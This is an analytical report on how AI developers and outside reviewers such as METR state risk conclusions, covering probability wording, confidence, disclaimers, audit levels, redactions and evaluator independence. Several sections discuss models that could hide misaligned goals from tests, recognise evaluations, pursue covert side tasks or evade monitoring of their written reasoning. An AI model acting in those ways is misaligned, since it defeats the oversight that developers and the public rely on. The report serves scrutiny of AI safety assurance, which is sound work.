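Neither scale would work for AI without changes, because neither distinguishes between probabilities below 1%. Intelligence analysts have no term for them, and the climate panel's lowest term covers both 1 in 101 and 1 in a million. For catastrophic risks, whether a release is acceptable depends on those differences. A scale for AI would need separate terms below 1%, each covering a roughly tenfold range, such as 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000.

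Fixing the definitions does not ensure that readers will follow them. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked 223 volunteers to read sentences from the panel's report and give the probability they thought each one conveyed. For both "very likely" and "very unlikely", the answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended. Answers also varied widely between volunteers, partly in line with their politics and their existing beliefs about climate change.

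*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) repeated the work with 25 samples of people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers' estimates were again closer to 50% than the official meanings. Putting the numerical range beside the word, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", brought the estimates closer to those meanings and helped readers distinguish the terms. Adding the range takes little effort, and the results were consistent across languages, so they are unlikely to be specific to English.

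The experiments tested lay readers of climate statements and did not involve probabilities as small as 1 in 10,000, which people may misread in other ways. If the pattern carries over, a developer that writes "very unlikely" about a catastrophe may alarm the public more than it intends, and readers will interpret the phrase to fit the trust or distrust they already have in the company. For both reasons, giving the number would also be in the developer's own interest.

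Developers who object that a figure like "0.05%" would look more precise than their evidence can give a range instead, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100". If their staff cannot agree even on a range that wide, they should tell readers so, because the word "low" would hide the disagreement.

### Words for confidence

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the grounds are for that estimate. Someone who has inspected a coin can give it a 50% chance of landing heads with high confidence, whereas someone who puts the chance of a disaster at 1% after an afternoon's thought should have very little confidence in that figure. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change expresses confidence on five levels, from very low to very high, based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and the degree of agreement.

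American intelligence agencies have had more trouble with confidence levels. A paper from the National Intelligence University reports that the 2007 version of the directive required analysts to give a level of confidence but never defined the levels, so analysts and agencies disagreed about what confidence should depend on and how it differed from likelihood. ODNI now tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. It also asks analysts to explain how far a judgement depends on its assumptions and, where appropriate, what signs would change it.

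Anthropic ran the two together when it raised its misalignment rating from "very low" to "low" because it had become less certain. There can be a good reason for moving the likelihood when confidence falls. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company puts a risk at 1 in 10,000, and then comes to think there is a 10% chance that its argument is broken, in which case the risk would be 1 in 100. Its best overall estimate becomes

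0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011

or about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the original figure. Nearly all of that comes from doubt about the argument. A reader who sees only the new rating may suppose that the models became more dangerous, when the company had in fact learned that it knew less about them. Two sentences would prevent this: one with the likelihood before and after, and one saying that confidence fell and why.

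### Whether readers notice disclaimers

All these forms work only if readers pay attention to the wording. There is little direct evidence on whether they do for AI, and research on disclaimers in other fields is not encouraging. *Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Disclaimers in Advertising* (Green and Armstrong, 2012) reviewed 18 experiments. The compulsory messages increased confusion in all of them, and were ineffective or harmful in the 15 that measured perceptions, attitudes or decisions. People skim advertisements, so careful readers of a risk report may do better. But Kipp's participants were reading an audit report, and they still became more confident in the accounts after reading a detailed description of a difficult matter.

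The content of a disclaimer seems to matter a great deal. Mercer, Palmiter and Taha (2010), in *Worthless Warnings?*, tested the warning that American regulators require in advertisements for investment funds, which says that past performance does not guarantee future results. It had no effect on how willing people were to invest or on the returns they expected. A blunter version, saying that high past returns generally do not persist, looked much more effective. The usual warning is a truism, so readers can accept it and still expect high returns to continue, which is the mistake that the blunter version contradicts.

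By that standard, "we did not examine whether the safeguards work" is a stronger disclaimer for an AI safety report than "this review does not constitute an endorsement", because it corrects a specific belief. The experiments by Budescu and colleagues support the same conclusion, since a range inside the sentence helped readers more than the panel's definitions did on their own.

Accounting standard-setters recognise that an explanation may not prevent misunderstanding. Where the law prescribes a report's wording, the IAASB requires the practitioner to consider whether readers might misunderstand the conclusion and whether an added explanation would help. If it would not, the practitioner must refuse the work unless the law compels it. Before accepting an engagement, the practitioner should also consider whether the client intends to use the practitioner's name inappropriately. A practitioner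 who finds a client already doing so must require it to stop.

AI evaluators could adopt the same practice by contract. An outside body that tests a model could insist on approving every sentence in which the developer names it, including in announcements and press briefings, because people who read only a headline won't see a disclaimer on page 140 of a system card. Each of those sentences should also state the limit on the evaluator's work. "Laboratory X tested the model for cyberattack skills and gave no view on our risk rating" is hard to shorten into an endorsement by accident, though someone could still do so deliberately.

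Researchers could cheaply test whether disclaimers stop readers from assuming that a named outside body agrees with a developer's safety judgement. They could show readers one of four versions of the same announcement, with no outside body mentioned, with its name alone, with its name and a general disclaimer, or with its name and a specific limit in the same sentence, and then ask whether an outside body agreed that the risk was low. If readers who saw the general disclaimer said yes about as often as those who saw the name alone, general disclaimers would be protecting the reviewer legally without correcting readers' impression.

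## How outside reviewers of AI companies state their conclusions

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk arguments several times since 2025. Each time, it had to say how far it agreed with a judgement it could not verify, and it devised its own ways to say this.

### The 2025 pilot

In October 2025 Anthropic published its pilot report on sabotage risk from the models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, along with two reviews. Bowman and colleagues credit the internal review to Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger. METR wrote the outside review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR saw a draft of the internal review while working on its own, so the two were not fully independent.

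METR began its review on 20 August with an unredacted draft. Anthropic also gave it sample data from alignment tests and the internal evidence behind an earlier threshold determination. METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions it expected its conclusion to depend on, and asked the company to confirm or deny each one. These included that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, and that Anthropic had not withheld anything its researchers would consider essential.

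To check the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers, and METR could also contact other staff. By the time METR published, it had interviewed one person, whose beliefs did not differ substantially from the company's answers. One interview is very thin evidence, but METR disclosed the number, so readers can take that into account.

METR's written follow-up questions achieved more. Anthropic had first answered that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out while still acting on them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Anthropic might not have found the error if METR had not asked.

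METR graded 16 claims on the quality of their reasoning, the adequacy of the information, and how far METR agreed with them. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might pursue misaligned aims by something like instinct, without reasoning about them in writing, so monitoring its written reasoning would not reveal them. METR thought this unlikely to create significant risk, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

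An earlier draft of METR's review of Anthropic's report listed 23 issues, six of them significant. The published version lists 12, three of them significant, mostly because Anthropic kept revising its report in response. The published review therefore gives METR's opinion of an argument that METR had helped improve.

The conclusion is less precise than the grades. Anthropic had called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". METR agreed in its summary that the risk was "low", and in its main assessment that it was "very low". Anthropic later treated "low" and "very low" as different ratings, but readers cannot tell whether METR intended a distinction.

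### Two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report

In March 2026 METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, the version of 11 February and one it received on 3 March. Both reviews are titled *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). METR recommends the review of the February version because it covers the report as originally received.

Between the two reviews, METR changed its verdict on only one of 15 claims, from "mostly agree" to "agree". In that claim, Anthropic said that models trained by its current practices were relatively unlikely to develop dangerous goals. METR objected in the first review that the argument dealt mainly with reinforcement learning, although such goals could also come from other stages of training. The second review does not include that objection.

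METR was more critical of the February version than of the pilot. It found significant issues with the reasoning behind eight of the 15 claims, compared with three of 16 in the pilot. It had also renamed the middle grade from "Non-critical" to "Significant issue(s)". The definitions are nearly the same, but a hurried reader would find the new label much more worrying.

One of METR's two major objections was that Anthropic's tests might have missed misalignment because the model could recognise them as tests. METR already knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had failed to catch. The other objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of the model's abilities beyond a small staff survey.

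METR marked itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It agreed that the tests had found no evidence of such goals, but as with covert capabilities in the August report, that finding is weaker evidence of safety if the model might have been able to hide them.

METR nevertheless agreed that the overall risk was "very low but not negligible". It said it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities emerging. Financial auditors reason similarly when they check a year-end estimate of unpaid bills against what customers later paid.

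The comparison works better for abilities than for catastrophes. Many users would probably have noticed a dramatic new ability within weeks. But even if a model had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, spread evenly over that year, the chance of six quiet weeks would be

0.5^(6/52) ≈ 92%

so a quiet start does little to show that a catastrophe is unlikely.

Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR, which marked the issues it dropped or downgraded as a result. One exchange concerned SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that Anthropic's SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at this than the published result suggested. METR became slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments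 contained undetected errors.

### Accepting the conclusion without the argument

METR's October 2026 review of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August report was based only on the internal version of the report, and Jurkovic and colleagues described their work as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had concluded, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

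The last point is the most damaging, because readers learn almost nothing from an answer of "low" if the company's methods would produce it whether the risk was low or high. In May METR had found the same fault in Anthropic's staff survey, and there too it accepted the conclusion but not the argument.

METR's conclusions do not exactly match any standard audit opinion. Its conclusion on the Opus 4.6 report is closest to a qualified opinion, because METR accepted most of the argument and named the parts it did not accept. Its October 2026 review is closer to a disclaimer of opinion, because the missing evidence affected the whole argument. The review is not an adverse opinion, because METR did not think Anthropic had reached the wrong answer. However, METR added that Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, and an auditor who disclaims an opinion would not say that about a company's accounts.

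Reviewers should include a best guess about risk because companies release models without waiting for proof, and governments and customers have to make decisions in the meantime. An expert's guess that the risk is low can inform those decisions even if the expert would not have accepted the company's argument for it. But a headline may quote the guess and omit the reviewer's judgement of the argument. A reviewer could make this less likely by putting both in one sentence, such as "We think the risk is low, but this report does not show it."

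The guess also won't stay valid for long. In all three of its reviews of sabotage and misalignment, METR agreed with Anthropic partly because of what the models could not yet do. A more capable successor would remove that support even if Anthropic made the same argument. The margin of safety may already be shrinking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

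A proper audit opinion would need a claim that the auditor could test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to speak of "auditing" and "verifying" because companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. She wants companies to publish the evidence so that a wider group can work out standards. If she is right, a careful reviewer should be giving mixed verdicts at this stage, as METR does, and a clean opinion would be a reason for suspicion.

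In its Frontier Risk Report, METR made its own assessment of how AI agents inside four companies might go out of control. Readers of such a report do not have to separate the reviewer's view of the risk from its view of someone else's argument, but they must trust the reviewer's judgement, which then needs the same scrutiny as a developer's.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

The table sets out the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) of Brundage and colleagues, with an interpretation of what a reader could conclude from a favourable result at each.

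| Level | What the auditor does | What a favourable result means | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and speaks mainly about a particular system | The claims about that system hold up if the company's information is accurate | The peak of current practice, recommended as a baseline |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and assesses risk across the company | Claims about the company's overall risk hold up, with less need to take its word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
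| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and assesses the full range of systems, processes and risks | The claims hold up with few untested assumptions | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Does enough to rule out material deception by the company | The claims hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues place METR's pilot review at AAL-1. Three of the paper's co-authors work at METR, so the rating is not independent, but it fits because METR had to take most of what Anthropic told it on trust. For instance, METR could not directly verify the company's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into its predecessors.

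The October 2026 review reaches AAL-1 at best, because METR relied entirely on a document written by the company. Such a review could hardly have exposed a problem like the missing filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms before the company knew about it. An AAL-2 audit would have a better chance, because the auditor would look at the company's systems as a whole. METR moved in that direction in its November work, for which Anthropic supplied extensive internal data.

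Audit levels such as AAL-1 and AAL-2 describe how thorough an audit is, not how safe the company is. An AAL-2 audit could find that a developer's safeguards are poor, and that finding would be more reliable than the same finding from an AAL-1 audit. A developer that advertised "AAL-2" without the findings could mislead readers into thinking the audit had judged its safeguards to be good.

### Do companies act on the findings?

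A review may be thorough and candid without changing what a company does. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, Harvard Kennedy School, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors try to measure from public documents whether reviews change what companies do.

Casper and his co-authors collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings from them. Of these, 211 were adverse results about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 met stricter criteria for significant risk.

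For each of the 179 findings, they looked for a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented it and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They found none for 154 findings (86%). Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one of those cases involved binding action.

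The 86% can include findings that companies acted on. A company may fix a weakness quietly to avoid drawing attackers to it, or fix it without crediting the outsider. It may also have already known about the problem. The definition covers only mitigations, so it would presumably exclude the useful corrections Anthropic made to its pilot report after METR's questions. Casper also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for stronger outside scrutiny, so he had a position before he began counting.

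Even so, for most significant findings, readers who have only public documents cannot tell whether the company fixed the problem or did nothing. The study recommends formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, modelled on those of oversight bodies in industries such as drugs, energy and finance. The response is the easiest of these to introduce, because a company can publish one without waiting for a regulator.

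### Money, vetoes and friendships

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things evaluators need. They should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. How far METR meets that standard is disputed.

METR is less financially dependent on the companies it evaluates than an accounting firm is on the companies it audits. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, reported that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, whereas an auditor earns fees from the company it audits. But AI companies give METR access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they measure use. METR uses these for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so a company could still hurt METR by withdrawing them.

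A company can influence a review more directly by controlling its publication. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October 2026 review. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic redacted nothing, that its feedback led only to minor changes, and that they changed no conclusions during its check. METR had defended a similar check of its pilot review as reasonable because it had seen sensitive material. METR understood that the check was meant to prevent leaks, and reported that it had not altered its conclusions or tone.

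These replies are credible but limited. A reviewer controlled by Anthropic would probably not have written "far from adequate", but readers see only the reviews that a company did not veto. Reviewers who know the company has a veto may also soften a draft before the company reads it, and counting redactions would not reveal that.

CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported in October 2026 that researchers and evaluators were worried about such restrictions, and that METR could now publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic has three tiers of evaluators, and those in the lowest, including the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, still need its approval before they publish. A review should therefore state which terms applied to it.

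The hardest criticism to answer concerns personal ties. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the same rules.

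METR deserves credit for disclosing its ties, but disclosure does not remove them. Its reviews so far could mean either that the risk really was low each time or that friendly reviewers were reluctant to reach a worse conclusion. METR's blunt criticism of Anthropic's reasoning makes the second explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because criticising an argument harms a company much less than rejecting its rating. A second reviewer with no such ties could provide a better test by grading the same claims without seeing METR's grades.

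Few organisations could review frontier AI companies, because reviewers need to understand how frontier models behave and how tests of them go wrong, and many people with that knowledge work for the developers or used to. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard terms of engagement to prevent companies from seeking out lenient reviewers. Strict rules of this kind would at first reduce the number of available reviewers further, although Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture and has begun talks with others, including the AI company Hugging Face.

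Having too few reviewers is a problem even for METR, which has six people working inside Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that six people cannot audit a frontier developer, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and would miss things in the areas they never reached. Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the examiners regulators station in large banks, but Krell pointed out that those banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established practice.

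Gyges objects to the same comparison for a different reason. Anthropic chose to let METR in and can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. More staff or better manners on both sides would not solve this. Until a law or an enforceable contract gives reviewers a right to continued access, readers should assume that the company granted access only for the review in question.

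### What a section on key matters would add

In the pilot, METR said Anthropic should spell out which evidence was critical, meaning that the conclusion would change if the evidence turned out to be wrong. Readers could make a similar complaint about METR's reviews, which give a grade for each of 15 or 16 claims and a severity for each issue, but leave readers to work out which of METR's doubts came closest to changing its overall verdict.

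A short section on key matters would supply this. Its entries could refer to the overall conclusion about the risk that METR already gives. The illustration below uses facts from METR's two reviews of the Opus 4.6 report, but METR did not write the illustration or choose the matter it covers.

| Part of the entry | Illustrative text |
|---|---|
| Matter | Could Opus 4.6 hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests? |
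| Why it mattered | If it could, the fact that the tests found no such goals would be weak evidence of safety. |
| What the reviewer did | Read the unredacted report and a draft of the internal review, questioned Anthropic, and consulted outside research and its own measurements. |
| What the reviewer concluded | Uncertain. The model may recognise artificial scenarios, and Anthropic's assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour. |
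| Why the overall conclusion still stands | The model has limited ability to carry out complex plans under monitoring, and weeks of public use produced no major incident. |
| What the company did | Sent a revised report on 3 March. The reviewer's verdict on this matter did not change. |

Current reviews most need the fifth row, which shows that METR accepted the rating despite doubting the tests, and that its acceptance depends on limits a later model might not have. The reviews contain all these facts, but readers have to assemble them from several places.

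Key matters can also include problems that the review resolved, as auditors' entries do. The pressure on Opus 4's written reasoning is a strong candidate. Anthropic had been mistaken about a premise of its argument, but METR describes how this came to light in an appendix, on page 19 of the pilot review. A reader deciding how far to trust Anthropic's next answer to a checklist would want that account much earlier in the review.

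The last row responds to the Belfer Center's finding. If every entry recorded what the company did, and the next review began with the previous entries, readers could follow a problem from one model to the next. For example, METR raised evaluation awareness as a significant issue in October 2025 and as part of a major objection in March 2026. In August 2026, Anthropic listed among its own limitations that models might recognise tests more often than it believed. A reader who opened only one of these documents would take the problem for a caveat about one model and miss that it had gone unresolved for ten months.

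## Reporting conclusions that rest on withheld evidence

In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but it could not publish most of the evidence behind the estimate. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and used it heavily. The estimate matters for safety because dangerous abilities could appear suddenly if AI greatly speeds up the development of better AI.

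### What METR found

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

The estimate compares the current pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025 and covers only well-specified tasks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

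The main evidence that readers can see is the growth of AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The "about twice" figure therefore depends partly on how METR analysed the scores.

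Readers have much less evidence for judging METR's other conclusions. METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It also found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but acknowledged that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers have none of that information because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz complained in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

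### The redaction statement and the table of evidence

METR began its assessment with a redaction statement, which discloses whether a company removed material and whether the conclusions depended on it. METR had secured the right to disclose both facts under its published approach to transparency. It reported that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR quoted Anthropic as saying that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

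Later in the document, METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR could not discuss key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (better methods that let a developer get more from the same computing power), or details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide, but said that the table or a note in the text covered every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

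A reader who doubts the conclusion about bottlenecks can learn from the table that detailed evidence exists and that METR has read it, but not how good the evidence is. Including the table is still much better than leaving out the evidence without saying so, because readers can see which conclusions they have to take on trust.

Readers also have to trust METR's interpretation. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Most of the METR staff on the project accepted the estimate of about two, but there was still disagreement within the team. METR concluded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal for such an important question.

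Reviewers in this position could also publish the estimate they would have made from the public evidence alone. The effect of the withheld evidence can be expressed in odds:

odds after all the evidence = odds from the public evidence × strength of the withheld evidence

Suppose reviewers put the chance of at least a doubling at 50% from public evidence and at 75% after seeing all the evidence. Their odds rose from 1:1 to 3:1, so the withheld evidence multiplied them by three. A sceptical reader who started at 20%, or odds of 1:4, and trusted the reviewers' interpretation would move to odds of 3:4, or about 43%. A multiplier close to one would mean that the redactions hardly mattered to this conclusion, while a multiplier of 50 would mean that almost all the confidence came from evidence outsiders could not examine.

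People who have seen the private evidence cannot easily ignore it, so colleagues who have not seen it should make the first estimate. The reviewers would also need to check that the multiplier did not itself reveal a secret.

### Gaps that a redaction statement can miss

A company can keep evidence out of a report without redacting anything. Halfway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had not yet reached a conclusion about the split, so there was no finding to redact. Readers know about the change because METR disclosed it.

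Another gap arises when a company never publishes the evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February report on automated research, METR had no specific redactions to comment on, but the report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A review can therefore report "no redactions" even when its main sources are secret. A fuller statement would also list the private evidence the reviewer used and any it requested but did not get.

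Readers who cannot check the evidence need to know more about the people who checked it. METR disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Both disclosures help readers decide how far to trust a judgement they cannot reconstruct, though neither shows that METR softened its conclusions.

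### The public and private versions of Anthropic's report

METR published a companion review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. It had access to both the public and private versions, so it could compare what Anthropic believed with what it told the public. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

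The understatement was partly a matter of wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

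Anthropic can fairly argue that a central estimate below two supports "not yet". But a doubling is also one of its policy's conditions for reaching the automated research threshold, so a reader of the public version would have thought the company was further from that threshold than it privately believed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already, based on her reading of METR's findings and Anthropic's policy.

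Anthropic could have avoided this problem by writing "Our best estimate is slightly below two, and it may be above two", which would not have told competitors how to work faster. The public version of a company's report should express the same degree of doubt about each conclusion as the full version, even if the company has to remove the reasons. A reviewer with both versions can check this sentence by sentence and publish the result without disclosing secrets.

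### Anthropic's reasons for redacting

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. He said that METR had formed its conclusions completely independently, and that many of them matched his own.

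He gave two reasons for withholding what was driving the speed-up. The information was commercially sensitive, and it could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. In October, Anthropic had also said that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors.

The roadmap argument is strong for details of a training method that competitors could copy. It is weaker for results that show only the size of an effect, though even these can reveal useful information. For example, METR published its conclusion that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which suggests to competitors that they should look for another cause.

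Commercial sensitivity is a much broader reason, since it could cover almost anything a company would rather keep private. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had a strong interest in protecting its lead whether or not secrecy made the world safer. A redaction statement should therefore give the reason for each group of redactions, so that readers can see how much the company removed for safety and how much for business.

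McCandlish called the decision a trade-off and thought Anthropic had chosen correctly. He may be right, but Anthropic was deciding about its own secrets. Under the international auditing rule, the auditor, not the company, must weigh the harm of publishing a key audit matter against the public benefit.

### Who may veto, redact and object

The terms for outside reviewers have varied widely, even within 2026. For METR's four-company report in May, each company first received a private report about its own models. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed, but had no editorial control. METR told readers that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

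That assurance is limited because, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026* (2026), a summary of the project, any company could have left silently at any point, and METR would have treated it as never having taken part. A company that expected an embarrassing result could therefore have left, and would not have needed a veto. There is no sign that a fifth company left, but readers would not know if one had.

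Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for outside evaluators in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* explains that evaluators in the first tier conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly challenge. METR is in the third tier, with access similar to an employee's and publication rights similar to those of second-tier evaluators. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices.

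OpenAI had let METR and Redwood Research test its monitoring of internal agents in a three-week exercise that summer. On 16 November it signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo Research. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and the table compares them with those for METR's work and Anthropic's tiers.

| Engagement | Can the company veto publication? | What can it redact? | What can the reviewer say about redactions? |
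|---|---|---|---|
| METR's four-company report, May 2026 | Not the final report, but a company could leave earlier without being named | Its own non-public evidence | METR stated whether redacted information was important to its conclusions |
| METR's misalignment review, October 2026 | Yes | Any part of the review | METR stated that Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| METR's acceleration assessment, November 2026 | METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely | Any non-public information. Anthropic's stated ground was the risk of speeding up other developers | Whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether findings depended on it |
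| Anthropic's first tier | Yes, because evaluators need approval | Approval covers the whole publication | Anthropic announced a right to challenge redactions only for the higher tiers |
| Anthropic's second and third tiers | No | For METR, limited categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture | Evaluators can challenge redactions publicly |
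| Apollo's assessment of OpenAI, from November 2026 | Partly: Apollo needs OpenAI's attestation to publish what staff say, unless it can establish the finding independently | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

McCandlish said the acceleration assessment was separate from the new arrangement for embedded evaluators. The narrower grounds in the third tier might have prevented some of the November redactions, since an estimate of algorithmic progress is neither customer data nor legally privileged. But CNA gives these categories only as examples, so Anthropic may still be able to argue that such an estimate qualifies. METR's first report under the new terms will be better evidence of their effect than the announcement.

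Apollo's terms rule out one bad reason for redacting, but they have a separate rule for statements by OpenAI staff. If an employee tells Apollo about a problem that Apollo cannot confirm elsewhere, Apollo needs a formal attestation from OpenAI before publishing it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This rule protects readers from rumours and OpenAI from misquotation, but it also lets OpenAI block publication of the evidence most likely to contradict its official account.

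Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired criticised the arrangement for making it easy for the company to hide what it wanted. They had been in a dispute with the company over sharing information with outsiders, so they were not neutral, but they knew how such collaborations worked. Mowshowitz adds that the assessors have no access to the company's Slack messages and can talk only to certain people. Reviewers may therefore not know that some evidence exists, in which case they cannot describe it in a redaction statement.

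A right to object publicly is an improvement on a veto. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR had proposed that developers allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. But if METR objects to a redaction that Anthropic says is necessary, readers cannot settle the dispute without seeing what Anthropic removed.

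### A second reviewer with full access

One way to test a conclusion that rests on withheld evidence would be to let a second organisation see everything the first reviewer saw. The second reviewer should record its own estimate before reading the first reviewer's. Readers could then see whether the two had independently reached similar conclusions. They still could not check the evidence themselves, and the reviewers might share mistaken assumptions.

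The second reviewer would need equally deep access. METR changed its mind about bottlenecks as it learned more, so a team that saw only a summary might repeat one of METR's earlier mistakes and appear to have found a real disagreement. Repeating the whole assessment would take a lot of work, since METR's took about 27 person-weeks.

A smaller review would cover only the redactions. The second reviewer would compare the full and published versions, decide whether each removal met the agreed grounds, and say whether the published version was misleading. This could have exposed the problem with "not yet by a factor of 2" without a new estimate of the speed-up. The company should not be the only one choosing this reviewer, because the way reviewers are chosen is already one of the main reasons to doubt that these assessments are independent.

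### A date for releasing the evidence

Some secrets lose their value over time. If research now moves twice as fast as it did, a method that would once have given a company a two-year lead might give it only one. Anthropic could therefore promise to publish certain redacted evidence after, say, 12 months, unless a named outside body agreed that release was still dangerous. Information that could help someone build a weapon may never be safe to publish, so the promise should exclude it.

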